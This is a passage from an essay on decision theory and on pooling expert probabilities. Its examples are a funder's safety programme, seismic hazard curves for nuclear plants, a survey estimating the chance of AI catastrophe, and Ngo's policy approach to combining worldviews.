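With equal weights on the three estimates, paying for the programme now has an expected gain of $48 million. Suppose a study could first establish whether the funder's 2% or the experts' 0.02% was correct. The funder would then pay only if it was 2%, for an expected gain of one third of $180 million, or $60 million. That is $12 million more than paying now, so the study is worth up to that much. If the funder's own estimate had only 5% of the weight, they should not pay for the programme without the study, but the study would still be worth up to $9 million (5% of $180 million).

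### Mean or median in earthquake design

Engineers who protect nuclear plants against earthquakes have had to choose between averages in practice. They start with a hazard curve, which gives the annual chance that shaking at a site will exceed each strength. Geologists disagree about where the faults are, how often they slip and how quickly shaking fades with distance, so analysts set up a tree of rival models, give each branch a weight and calculate a curve for each branch.

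But the plant needs one design. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and an industry research institute jointly sponsored guidance on probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA). According to that guidance, *Recommendations for PSHA*, disagreements among experts had led to disagreements about how much shaking a plant at a given site should be designed for.

The mean curve is the linear average of the models' annual chances at each strength of shaking. The median curve has half the weight above it and half below, and other fractiles divide the weight differently. Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues explain in *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies* that many studies publish all of these, and that a wider spread between them indicates more uncertainty.

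The choice of average can matter a great deal. Suppose five equally weighted models put the annual chance of damaging shaking at one in a million, one in 300,000, one in 100,000, one in 30,000 and one in 3,000. The median is one in 100,000, but the mean is about one in 13,000, and nearly nine tenths of the mean comes from the last model.

McGuire, Cornell and Toro argue in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* that if decision-makers need a single hazard curve, the mean is always preferable to a fractile. They say it fits modern interpretations of probability and the precedents of safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. The cost-benefit argument uses the same two-line algebra as before. If damage costs the same whichever model is right, the expected loss is proportional to the mean chance of damage, and using the median would leave out most of that loss. Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer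 argued for fractiles instead. The obvious advantage of a fractile is that one far-fetched model with a small weight can't control the design.

But fractiles, unlike the mean, depend on how an analyst divides uncertainty between randomness and doubt about which model is right, and a safety standard shouldn't depend on that choice. One analyst might assume that earthquakes strike at random across a region, at a known average rate. Another might assume that the region has a number of hidden faults in unknown positions. With so little known about the faults, the two approaches give about the same mean hazard. But the second analyst has turned some of the randomness into uncertainty about which model is right, so the fractiles are much further apart. In an extreme case, one person says that a disaster has a 1% chance, and another says there is a 1% chance that it is certain and a 99% chance that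 it is impossible. They would accept the same bets on the disaster, but the first person's median is 1% and the second's is zero.

*Impact Site Response Epistemic Uncertainty Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis Framework*, from the engineering contractor Bechtel, makes a practical case for fractiles. It reports that collecting more data about a site can narrow the uncertainty and so lower the ground motion at the 84th percentile, while the mean is less sensitive. A company therefore gets less benefit from paying for more data under rules based on the mean. This is a reasonable point about incentives, but it doesn't make a fractile a better estimate of the danger.

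American practice has moved towards the mean. An older NRC guide used a reference probability taken from median hazard estimates at 29 sites in the central and eastern United States. NRC's *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion* (2007) offers an alternative that targets a mean annual probability of one in 100,000 that an earthquake will begin to deform important structures permanently. Applicants can use another method if they can justify it. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, NRC staff asked all American power-reactor operators to re-evaluate their earthquake hazards under the guidance then in force. The industry still uses means too. A January 2026 white paper on emergency planning zones from its trade association, NEI (2026), used a mean frequency of three in 100,000 a year as a cut-off for the earthquakes that planners should consider.

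### The cosmologist's one in 230

The far-fetched model is a more serious problem when there is no data, such as earthquake records, to constrain the weights. In a thought experiment from the EA Forum, a journalist asks a cosmologist about the risk that our universe is a computer simulation whose operators will shut it down. The cosmologist says he has no idea. When pressed for numbers, he says the chance is above one in 10¹⁰⁰ but he doesn't know its order of magnitude. He therefore gives a 1% probability to each of the 100 orders of magnitude from there up to certainty.

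The journalist reports that a renowned cosmologist puts the risk at one in 230. The arithmetic is correct. If someone spreads their belief about p evenly over the orders of magnitude from a to 1, the density at p is 1 ÷ [p × ln(1/a)]. Multiplying by p and integrating gives a mean of

(1 − a) ÷ ln(1/a),

which is 1/230 when a is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The cosmologist protests that his median was one in 10⁵⁰. But he gave a 1% probability to the chance being between 10% and 100%, and that top slice supplies 90% of the mean.

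This is awkward for anyone who uses the linear average. In the thought experiment, the chance of an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs is around one in a million this century, a figure based on evidence. The simulation risk is more than 4,000 times as high and rests on no evidence. It seems a danger can rank high simply because it is hard to disprove. The cosmologist might even have to accept a device that the inventor of the example would refuse to use, one that would end the simulation risk for good but had a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying the universe.

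Defenders of the average reply that the cosmologist's starting beliefs are at fault. We can check their arithmetic with 100 imaginary urns, one for each slice, in which the share of black marbles matches the slice. If someone picks an urn at random and draws a marble from it, the chance that the marble is black is about one in 230, and nobody would bet as if it were one in 10⁵⁰. If the cosmologist's numbers are probabilities in the normal sense, he must accept the journalist's figure.

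His numbers are also a poor description of ignorance. The mean is very sensitive to the lower limit, which he chose arbitrarily.

| Lowest chance considered | Mean |
|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.3% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.43% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.043% |

The upper end matters even more. If he had ruled out only the top three of his 100 slices, the mean would have fallen to about one in 220,000. One commenter noted that the Jeffreys prior, a standard way to represent ignorance about a yes-or-no event, gives 50%. Few people would accept that for a simulation shutdown either, because most strange claims are false, and the cosmologist evidently didn't put everything he knows into his numbers.

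Experience would correct some of the exaggeration. Suppose his figures described an annual risk. After 5,000 years without a shutdown, the same updating that favoured the durable institution would lower the risk for the next year from one in 230 to about one in a million. (This ignores the fact that nobody could have observed a shutdown.) But experience doesn't help with a danger that could arise only once, or only in future, and people most often have to guess about such dangers.

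So the averaging isn't to blame, but the reply doesn't give the cosmologist other numbers to use. The commenter who mentioned the Jeffreys prior admitted having no good way to recommend for turning a clever argument into a probability. This gap matters with a linear average because the result depends mostly on the weight given to the most alarming possibility, and people may choose that weight carelessly. People easily turn "I can't rule it out" into 1%, although it could equally mean one in a million.

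More familiar estimates have the same structure. Suppose someone gives a 5% weight to a model in which advanced AI almost certainly kills everyone, 70% to a model in which the chance is 1%, and 25% to one in which it is one in a trillion. The linear average is 5.7%, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from the first model. Doubling the risk in the second model would raise the average only to 6.4%. Working out whether the first model deserves a weight of 5% or 0.5% would improve the estimate far more.

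Another commenter thought the journalist should have written that the cosmologist sees a 1% chance of living in a high-risk world. That wording makes the weakest number visible. It also suggests a different response, checking whether the 1% is justified before spending heavily on protection.

The funder can run the same check on the 2%. Suppose it came from spreading probability evenly over orders of magnitude, as the cosmologist did, rather than from a model. The mean would be above the 0.2% break-even unless the funder considered more than 217 orders of magnitude, so this method would almost automatically justify the $20 million, and a similar payment against any other hazard with the same potential loss. The funder should therefore count the 2% as a rival model only if they can give reasons for the 10% and the 20% behind it.

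## When several probabilities are averaged separately

Suppose the funder has no view of their own and gives Experts A and B equal weight. Both experts think the programme is worth $2 million, so both would refuse to pay $20 million for it. But the funder averages the experts' estimates of each of the two probabilities separately, then multiplies the averages.

| | Chance the hazard arises | Chance the programme then prevents the loss | Chance the money averts the loss | Expected benefit |
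|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 20% | 0.1% | 0.02% | $2 million |
| Expert B | 0.1% | 20% | 0.02% | $2 million |
| Average each column, then multiply | 10.05% | 10.05% | 1.01% | $101 million |
| Multiply each expert's answers, then average | – | – | 0.02% | $2 million |

Averaging the columns first makes the programme look fifty times as valuable as either expert thinks it is, so the funder pays for something that both experts rejected. This can happen because the calculation never uses the experts' overall estimates. An average of those estimates can't overturn an answer that all the experts share.

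If the funder's own estimate also gets equal weight, the averages are 10.03% for the hazard and 13.4% for the programme. Multiplying them gives 1.34%, about twice the correct linear average of 0.68%. The funder should pay either way, but multiplying the averages would lead it to expect about twice the benefit it should.

Ngo describes the same mistake in a decision about applying to university. On one worldview, you would very likely get into MIT but regret going, while on another you have almost no chance of getting in but would be happy there. Neither worldview gives you much reason to work hard on an application, yet averaging the chance of admission and the value of attending separately suggests "a medium-good chance of a medium-good opportunity".

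Ngo gives no figures, but suppose the first worldview implies a 90% chance of getting in and a 5% chance of being happy there, and the second implies 5% and 90%. Under either worldview, the chance of getting in and being happy is 4.5%. Averaging each probability separately gives 47.5% for both, and multiplying those averages gives 22.6%. If applying is worth the effort only when the chance of getting in and being happy is above 10%, it isn't worth it under either worldview, but the averaged probabilities imply that it is.

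Ngo expected readers to object that people should combine only the final expected values, not average each probability separately. He answered that people who defer to others usually do average separately, because they defer on one belief at a time. Surveys encourage this by publishing an average for each question.

### Why the order matters

Let h be an expert's probability for the hazard and s the same expert's probability that the programme then works. Write h̄ and s̄ for the weighted averages across experts. Multiplying out the differences from these averages gives

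(h − h̄)(s − s̄) = hs − h̄s − s̄h + h̄s̄.

Averaging both sides across the experts turns each of the last three terms into h̄s̄, with two minus signs and one plus, so

average of hs = h̄s̄ + average of (h − h̄)(s − s̄).

The last term is the covariance across experts. It is negative when experts who give an above-average estimate for one probability tend to give a below-average estimate for the other. Expert A's estimate is 9.95 percentage points above the average for the hazard and 9.95 below it for the programme, and Expert B's estimates are the reverse. The covariance is therefore −0.99%, which reduces the 1.01% to 0.02%.

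The error can also go the other way. If one expert had answered 20% to both questions and the other 0.1% to both, the average for each question would still be 10.05%, but the experts' overall estimates would average 2%. The same two averages are therefore consistent with an average overall estimate of either a tenth of break-even or ten times break-even.

Averaging log-odds reduces the problem when probabilities are small, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The log-odds average of each column is 1.56%, and their product is 0.024%, which is nearly right. But if one expert says 99% and 1%, and the other says 1% and 99%, each expert's product is about 1%, while both log-odds averages are 50% and their product is 25%.

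There is also a more intuitive way to see what goes wrong. The programme matters only if the hazard arises, and if it does, Expert A was probably right about it, having given it a 20% chance when Expert B gave it 0.1%. If the funder started with equal trust in both, the hazard's arrival should raise the weight on Expert A to 99.5%. But Expert A thinks the programme is nearly useless. With the new weights, the programme's chance of working is

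0.995 × 0.1% + 0.005 × 20% ≈ 0.2%,

and 10.05% × 0.2% is about 0.02%, as it should be. The funder's mistake was to use today's weights for a question that arises only in a world where one expert has just done much better than the other.

### Independent events

Separate averaging can also go wrong when every expert agrees that two events are independent. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps. Two engineers agree that one pump's failure doesn't change the probability of the other failing, but they disagree about how reliable this make of pump is.

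| | Chance a given pump fails | Chance both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer 1 | 10% | 1% |
| Engineer 2 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Linear average of each column | 5.5% | 0.505% |
| 5.5% multiplied by itself | – | 0.303% |

Under the linear average, the failures are no longer independent. If one pump fails, the chance that the other fails rises from 5.5% to 9.2%.

Elkin and Pettigrew list preserving independence among the properties that people might want from a pooling rule. They cite an argument by Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli that a group whose rule doesn't preserve independence will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The linear average can't produce such a loss by itself, because an average of consistent sets of probabilities is also consistent. To lose money this way, the group has to use a second price as well. For example, it might sell a $1,000 ticket on both pumps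 failing for $3.03, because its members all believe the pumps fail independently, and buy the ticket back for $5.05, the price from the averaged column.

A geometric average over the four combinations of failing and working would keep the pumps independent, which isn't always an advantage. If the plant's manager doesn't know which engineer to believe, a failure of the first pump is evidence that Engineer 1 is right about this make of pump, so the manager should then consider the second more likely to fail. Multiplying 5.5% by itself leaves out this evidence and understates the chance of losing both pumps by 40%.

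### Chains of steps

The errors grow when a disaster requires many steps. Suppose four safeguards must all fail, and each of four inspectors trusts a different one. Each inspector gives their trusted safeguard a 1% chance of failing and each of the others a 90% chance, so each puts the chance of disaster at 0.9³ × 0.01, or 0.73%. The average estimate for each safeguard is 67.75%, and multiplying the four averages gives 21%, about 29 times any inspector's own estimate.

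Suppose instead that a pessimist gives each of the four failures a 90% chance and an optimist gives each 10%. The pessimist's chance of disaster is 65.6% and the optimist's is 0.01%, so the linear average of the two is 32.8%. Averaging each step separately gives 50%, and multiplying the four averages gives only 6.25%. Separate averaging therefore exaggerates the danger when experts disagree about which step will prevent the disaster, and understates it when some experts are more worried than others about every step.

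### A survey about AI catastrophe

In 2022, the Future Fund, a charitable fund, held an essay contest to find arguments that might change its estimates about AI. It estimated that if someone built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), there was a 15% chance of a catastrophe from the AGI getting out of control. It said that a figure of 3%, for example, would greatly change its plans. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry, argued that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The entry was also posted on the EA Forum under the name Froolow.

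Bates, a health economist, started from a 2021 report in which Joseph Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps and got about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. Bates adapted the steps to the contest's question and surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. For each step, respondents were supposed to assume that the earlier steps had happened.

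| Step, if someone builds AGI | Average, all 42 | Average, 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It gets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
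| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Answer when asked for the overall chance directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates thought the 18.7% figure did not reflect how uncertain people were about each step. He borrowed a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. A computer separately picks a random respondent's answer to each of the six questions, then multiplies the six answers. Bates did this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. The log-odds average of the products, the essay's headline figure, was 1.6%.

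Low answers affect a product more than high ones. Changing one answer from 60% to 10% divides the product by six, while changing it to 100% multiplies the product by less than two. Bates argued that people overlook this when they expect high and low answers to cancel out.

The same method applied to Experts A and B shows what the random picking does. It produces four equally likely combinations.

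| Hazard answer from | Programme answer from | Chance the money averts the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A (20%) | A (0.1%) | 0.02% |
| B (0.1%) | B (20%) | 0.02% |
| A (20%) | B (20%) | 4% |
| B (0.1%) | A (0.1%) | 0.0001% |

Only the first two combinations belong to real people. The linear average of all four is 1.01%, exactly what the funder got by averaging the columns. In general, when a computer picks each answer independently, the linear average of the products approaches the product of the linear averages, however many times it picks. A commenter on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, predicted that this would hold for the survey. Bates checked, and the two figures were 9.65% and 9.74%. (Bates attributed the small difference to missing answers.)

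| Calculation, all respondents | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Log-odds average for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Linear average for each step, then multiply | 9.74% |
| Linear average of the 5,000 random products | 9.65% |
| Log-odds average of the 5,000 random products | 1.6% |
| Log-odds average of the respondents' own products | 2.3% |
| Log-odds average of the respondents' direct answers | 23.2% |

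Picking answers independently loses the connections between one person's answers. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and gives an example: if AGI copies the human brain, that might affect both when it arrives and how hard it is to align. Bates tried to allow for such connections but decided that doing so would take a better statistician.

Each person's answers to the survey questions seem to be correlated. When another commenter complained about optimistic outliers, Bates counted the answers below 10%. Five people gave one such answer, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four. That makes 19 low answers, ten of them from three people. About 24% of the respondents gave at least one answer below 10%. If all of them answered every question, choosing an answer to each question at random would produce combinations with at least one low answer roughly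 40% of the time. Random picking therefore makes low-risk views look more common than they were. Bates saw some evidence of correlation in these counts, but not enough to change the conclusion.

A few outliers also had a large effect on the headline estimate. When Bates removed the most extreme answers at a commenter's suggestion, the estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

Multiplying each respondent's own answers together avoids the invented combinations, but the log-odds average of the products is still only 2.3%. When Bates asked the same people for the overall chance directly, the log-odds average of their answers was ten times as high. The essay calls the answers consistent because the group's 18.7% was close to its 23.2%, but that doesn't show that individuals were consistent. Some respondents may have hesitated to give extreme answers, or forgotten to assume that the earlier steps had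 happened, as one commenter suspected. Answering 50% to all six questions, perhaps only to avoid seeming overconfident, implies a 1.6% chance of catastrophe.

A chain of steps also leaves out any other route to the same disaster. One commenter suggested calculating the risk under several models and averaging only the final figures. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, also warns about the limits of "linear" models like the chain of steps. Grossi discusses a different model, in which any one of several layers of protection could prevent an AI catastrophe. Someone with no idea how likely each layer is to fail, Grossi argues, should put the overall risk higher than it first appears, because of how the layers are related.

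### Which mean should guide a bet

Commenters also argued about whether anyone should bet at 1.6%. One, who worked for a Future Fund supporter and wasn't involved in the judging, argued for the linear average using a game, much as Ord had with his gamble. Your chance of winning the game is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and a round pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. A round is therefore worth $5 at the linear average of 25%, but looks like a loss of about $10 at the log-odds average of about 10%.

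Another commenter noted that Bates's own results give a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the overall risk, so it can't be 1.6% even if every other world is safe. This argument is decisive if the random products describe worlds we might live in, as the essay presents them.

Bates and some commenters replied that the log-odds average is a reasonable default for combining forecasts. But most of the 5,000 products combine answers from several people, so an extreme product is usually not the estimate of any one forecaster who might know something others don't.

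Bates didn't insist on either average and thought the spread of risks mattered more than any single figure. The comments compare this to buying a house with about a 10% chance of catching fire each year, then learning from a builder that the chance is 50% for houses wired by an electrician called Smith and 1% for the rest. You should sell or rewire a Smith house and do very little about any other, so the first step is to find out who wired yours.

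This is good advice if you can find out. Until then, you still have to decide whether to buy insurance, and its expected value depends on the linear average. If one house in five is Smith's, the average is 10.8%.

Dividing AI risk into different kinds of world is also harder than sorting houses by electrician. One survey respondent might give a 50% chance of catastrophe because they expect something like a coin toss in 2040. Another might think alignment is equally likely to be very easy or very hard, with a 1% chance of catastrophe if it's easy and a 99% chance if it's hard. Both would write 50%, but only the second view gives a funder a reason to investigate which kind of world we live in. The survey answers don't distinguish between these views, so the spread of random products doesn't show how much a funder could gain by investigating.

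### Averaging the experts' valuations

The funder can avoid these errors by asking each expert for a joint estimate, which keeps that expert's probabilities for all the linked questions together. The funder then calculates each option's expected value using each expert's figures and averages the results. Paying for the programme has an expected loss of $18 million by each expert's figures, so the average is also a loss of $18 million.

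If the experts value the outcomes in the same way, this method can't overturn a ranking that they all share. Let Eᵢ(a) and Eᵢ(b) be the values of options a and b on expert i's figures. The difference between the averages is

w₁[E₁(a) − E₁(b)] + w₂[E₂(a) − E₂(b)] + … + wₙ[Eₙ(a) − Eₙ(b)].

If every expert prefers a, every bracket is positive. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the total is positive too.

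The average can still favour an option that is nobody's first choice. If one expert values projects A, B and C at $10 million, $8 million and nothing, and another values them at nothing, $8 million and $10 million, B has the highest average. B is a reasonable compromise, since neither A nor C is preferred to it by both experts.

Putting both questions on the same form is not enough to get a joint estimate. A single expert might think that the hazard could take two equally likely forms, one with Expert A's probabilities and the other with Expert B's. If asked separately how likely the hazard is and how often the programme would work, this expert could answer 10.05% both times and make the funder's mistake without a second expert being involved. Some of Bates's respondents said that they had complicated views of this kind that they could not express in the survey. The funder should ask for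 separate answers under each scenario, multiply them, and show the expert the result. If the product surprises the expert, the expert should revise their estimates before the funder uses it.

Sometimes experts answer only one of the questions. If four different people give the funder two estimates for the hazard (20% and 0.1%) and two for the programme (also 20% and 0.1%), the funder has no joint estimates to average. The average chance that the money averts the loss could be anything from 0.02% to 2%, depending on how the hazard estimates pair with the programme estimates. The funder could describe each view of the hazard to the people who know about the programme and ask how well it would work if that view were correct.

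The method also requires a common measure of value. Suppose Expert B counts future generations and puts the loss at $1 trillion instead of $10 billion. On B's figures, the programme is then worth $200 million, and the average is $101 million, although no probability has changed. Ngo points out that multiplying all of a person's values by 1,000 wouldn't change their choices but would greatly increase their influence on a sum. When people's values differ, he prefers to combine their advice, an approach the next section discusses.

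### Agreeing for contradictory reasons

Even a unanimous ranking can be less persuasive than it looks. Experts A and B both reject the programme, but Expert A does so because they think it hardly ever works, and Expert B because they think the hazard is very unlikely. Each thinks the other's reason is badly wrong.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) criticises the principle that if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. He thinks a shared preference carries no weight unless people also share their reasons for it. His argument applies even when everyone is rational, because people can have good reasons that conflict. This happens most easily under uncertainty, where people can disagree about both how likely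 the outcomes are and how good they are, and still choose the same action. *Philippe Mongin*, a memorial article, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler responded in 2004 with a narrower principle. They used the example of two men who agree to fight a duel because each expects to win. If each man puts his own chance of winning at 90%, and values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, each expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5, or 0.4, from the duel, so both want it. But whoever wins, the two men's combined value is 1 − 5, or −4. They can't both have a 90% chance of winning, and an outsider who cares about both men should stop them.

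Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore require society to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the probabilities that matter to the choice. They prove that, under some technical conditions, society's probabilities must be a linear average of its members' probabilities, and its values a weighted sum of its members' values. In the duel, society would average the men's beliefs and values separately, which rightly overturns their agreement.

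Their result averages each person's whole set of probabilities, including the probability that the hazard arises and the programme then works, so it doesn't support averaging the hazard and programme probabilities separately. Experts A and B both put this combined probability at 0.02%. If they also value the loss in the same way, society should reject the programme, as they do.

Theorists still disagree about how much of the unanimity principle to keep. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces impossibility results about combining preferences under uncertainty to spurious unanimity, in which people agree on a choice because their disagreements about beliefs and tastes cancel out. It also proves that when beliefs are ranges of probabilities instead of single figures, a related principle conflicts with respecting people's tastes, even if everyone has the same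 beliefs.

The funder might still have a good reason to overrule both experts. Expert A may be right about the hazard and Expert B about the programme, in which case the money would have a 4% chance of averting the loss. If the chance is otherwise 0.02%, a 4.5% probability that this combination is correct is enough to justify paying. Averaging the columns gives the combination a 25% probability, because it treats who is right about the hazard as independent of who is right about the programme.

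Whether that is reasonable depends on why the experts gave their answers. If Expert A got the 20% from historical records and the 0.1% from an unrelated engineering test, the funder can accept one figure and question the other. But if Expert A expects the hazard to develop within hours, that speed would make it both more likely to catch people unprepared and almost impossible for the programme to stop. Anyone who accepts A's 20% for that reason should also accept the 0.1%. Combining the 20% with Expert B's figure for the programme would describe a hazard that neither expert believes in.

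## Deciding without a single combined probability

So far, the funder has always compared a single probability with the break-even figure of 0.2%. The funder can also decide without one, either by working out the best choice under each set of beliefs and combining the results, or by keeping everyone's probabilities and applying a rule to the whole range.

### Combining advice

Ngo proposes combining recommendations, which he calls the policy approach. He intends it for people who can't merge several worldviews into one because they lack the time, the information or the understanding. A worldview in his sense can be an ideology, a scientific paradigm, a moral theory or one person's outlook, as long as you can work out its opinions without consulting any other. The approach has three steps:

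1. Estimate from the record how useful each worldview's advice is.
2. Ask which decisions matter most on each worldview.
3. Combine the advice into one plan. A worldview gets more influence if its advice is better, and most of that influence goes to the decisions that matter most to it.

One way to decide without a single combined probability is to imagine a parliament. Each worldview has a delegate, whose number of votes is proportional to the worldview's weight. The delegates spread their votes over the possible plans, and a lottery then picks a plan, with each plan's chance proportional to its votes.

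Delegates can also trade. Suppose a foundation gives 60% of the weight to a worldview focused on pandemics and 40% to one focused on AI, and has to choose a director and a research budget. The pandemic delegate assigns 80 points to getting its preferred director and 20 to getting its preferred budget, and the AI delegate does the opposite. If they hold a separate lottery for each decision, with odds matching their weights, the pandemic delegate expects 60 points and the AI delegate 40. They get 80 each if they agree that the pandemic delegate picks the director and the AI delegate sets the budget.

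Ngo's main reason for the approach is that averaging probabilities discards information before anyone has used it to compare options. In his university example, experts A and B would both advise against the safety programme, so the funder would refuse to fund it without multiplying two misleading averages.

The funder could also avoid that mistake by averaging the experts' overall valuations. Ngo objects that this requires a common unit of value, and that one worldview can then dominate the average. He mentions Pascal's mugging, in which someone asks for money and promises an astronomical reward that is very unlikely to arrive, but is so large that paying has the higher expected value. If arguments like this are valid under one worldview, its expected values can be high enough to settle every decision, even if the mugger's promise has no weight under any other worldview.

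One proposed remedy is to rescale each worldview's valuations so that they all have the same mean and variance. Ngo points out that the result then depends on how finely you list the options. Suppose a weekend in Paris is worth 10 on one worldview and staying at home is worth 0. The two options are 2 standard deviations apart. If you instead list four ways of getting to Paris, each worth 10, the gap between Paris and home grows to 2.5, so the worldview gains a quarter more influence even though nobody's opinion has changed.

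A worldview can also predict well but give bad advice. Ngo's example is a worldview that tells people not to believe extreme claims. It is right far more often than wrong, but the few exceptions may be the most valuable opportunities. On the funder's own figures, predicting that a programme like this one won't avert a loss will be right 98% of the time. Refusing 100 such programmes would save $2 billion, but the funder would expect two of them to have averted losses of $10 billion each.

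Ngo also thinks the approach explains why people should rely mainly on their own worldview, even when many others look just as trustworthy. People know how to apply their own worldview to their situation, but they may be unable to get usable advice from someone else's, even if it is reasonable. This is a good reason to prefer one's own plans in a career or a research project, but a weaker one for the funder, who understands exactly what Experts A and B advise.

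### Judging and reconciling worldviews

Advice is harder to score than predictions. If you get advice from a worldview about a dozen areas and enter only one, you never find out how the rest of the advice would have worked, whereas you can check predictions about all twelve. Ngo accepts that people will usually have to judge worldviews by their predictions, but wants them to treat accuracy as a proxy for good advice. Ngo therefore thinks they should care less about overconfidence, which often leaves the ranking of options unchanged, and more about whether a worldview was right about something that most people got wrong.

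Calibration matters most when the decision is close. In the 2022 discussion about deferring to Yudkowsky, Ngo gave the example of someone who puts the chance of solving nanotechnology within a decade at 90% when it should be 50%. They would probably recommend working on it either way. Similarly, the funder's decision about the programme is the same at 2% and 1%, but it changes between 0.3% and 0.1% because break-even lies between those two figures.

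Shah agreed that the results of past advice would be the better guide, but thought they were extremely hard to assess. He gave them 7 out of 10 for how well they predict someone's future impact and 1 out of 10 for ease of evaluation. He gave people's stated beliefs 3 and 5 on the same two measures. Ngo thought Shah was too pessimistic, since Yudkowsky's main impact had been to get people working on alignment much earlier, which they both considered good. Shah replied that even in this easy case he didn't know how many researchers Yudkowsky had discouraged, how many would have taken up the subject anyway, or whether his forceful rhetoric had led people to focus on the wrong problems.

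A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong thought that the policy approach was "totally the wrong direction". The commenter argued that most worldviews contain strong claims about a few things and little about the rest, so people can usually merge them piece by piece, taking their view on each topic from whichever worldview has a definite claim about it. When two claims conflict, the commenter thought, people should look into why each one works where it does. Until they have done so, they should admit that one must be wrong and that they don't know which.

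Ngo replied that this works for academic disciplines such as economics and biology but not for broader outlooks. An environmentalist may know little about the economy, and a neoliberal little about the environment, but each is confident that the details will prove their side right. He agreed that people should examine the reasons behind a worldview when they can, but his proposal was for cases where they have to act before they can do so. By the end of the exchange, the two nearly agreed.

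The commenter's advice is good for the funder, who has only two experts to question. Suppose Expert A has studied only the hazard and Expert B only the programme. If the funder takes each claim from the expert who knows about it, the funder should pay, as an earlier calculation showed. If each expert were instead represented by a delegate, both delegates would vote to refuse, and the funder would never find out that each expert had studied only one of the two questions.

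Another problem is that delegates have to understand one another to bargain well, and the approach was supposed to help people who can't. Delegates might also threaten each other, or misstate their priorities to get a better deal. Ngo concedes that this looks like replacing a hard problem with a harder one. He answers that he only needs rough, good-faith bargains over a handful of decisions, and that people find negotiation more intuitive than rules for averaging beliefs. This is plausible for a committee whose members hold the different views, but a single funder who plays all the delegates can easily let the view they already favour win.

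Voting can also produce odd results. Ngo imagined that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had correctly predicted that computing power would drive AI progress, but also believed that individuals can't affect the future. His good predictions would earn him a lot of weight, although he would have no idea which actions make a difference. Shah thought a parliament solved this, since a delegate with no preferences wouldn't influence the result. Ngo pointed out that if the delegate came to prefer one plan very slightly, all of the delegate's weight would suddenly go to that plan. The other delegates might then offer the Kurzweil delegate control over things they didn't care about.

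### How to split a budget

If the worldviews disagree about many spending decisions, the simplest compromise is to give each a share of the budget. Ngo thinks splitting the budget loses little value, because half the money is usually much more than half as good as all of it. How much it loses depends on how quickly the returns to spending diminish.

Suppose there are two worldviews, one with a weight of w and the other with 1 − w, and that on each of them only its own projects are worth anything. If spending a share y of the budget produces f(y) of value, and the first worldview gets a share x, the expected value is

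w f(x) + (1 − w) f(1 − x).

At the best split, moving one more dollar in either direction makes no difference, so

w f′(x) = (1 − w) f′(1 − x),

where f′ is the value of the last dollar. With logarithmic returns, f′(y) is 1/y, and the equation gives x = w. Each worldview should get a share equal to its weight. With square-root returns, f′(y) is proportional to 1/√y, and the shares should be in proportion to the squares of the weights. With constant returns, the last dollar is always worth the same, so everything should go to the worldview with more weight.

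| Returns, with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 | Best split | Value lost by splitting 1/3 to 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (each doubling of the money adds the same value) | 33% and 67% | None |
| Square root (four times the money does twice as much good) | 20% and 80% | 1.2% |
| Constant (twice the money does twice as much good) | 0% and 100% | 16.7% |

Splitting the budget in proportion to the weights is therefore a good rule of thumb when returns diminish, but it loses a lot of expected value when they don't. These figures also assume that the projects each worldview recommends are equally valuable by that worldview's own estimate. If the first worldview, with a weight of one third, implies that its projects are worth ten times as much as the second's, the share that maximises expected value rises to 83% with logarithmic returns and 96% with square-root returns. Giving it only a third would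 then no longer maximise expected value. Ngo accepts this because he doesn't want all the money to go to the worldview with the biggest claims.

The choice of weights still matters. With square-root returns, cutting a worldview's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers its best share of the budget from 50% to about 16%, a bigger shift than the fifth Shah had pointed to. Ngo replied to Shah that worldviews could trade influence, so a big change in weight might make a much smaller difference to the overall plan. Shah thought trading would prevent some waste, but that supporters of every worldview would still compete for the same money and people.

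In *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, Anders Sandberg responded to Robin Hanson by testing how widely to spread effort. Hanson had defended his research on emulating human brains by noting that perhaps 100 times as many people were working on ordinary AI, although it probably wasn't 100 times as likely to come first. Hanson thought effort should be spread more evenly than the probabilities, because the first people to study a scenario make the easiest discoveries.

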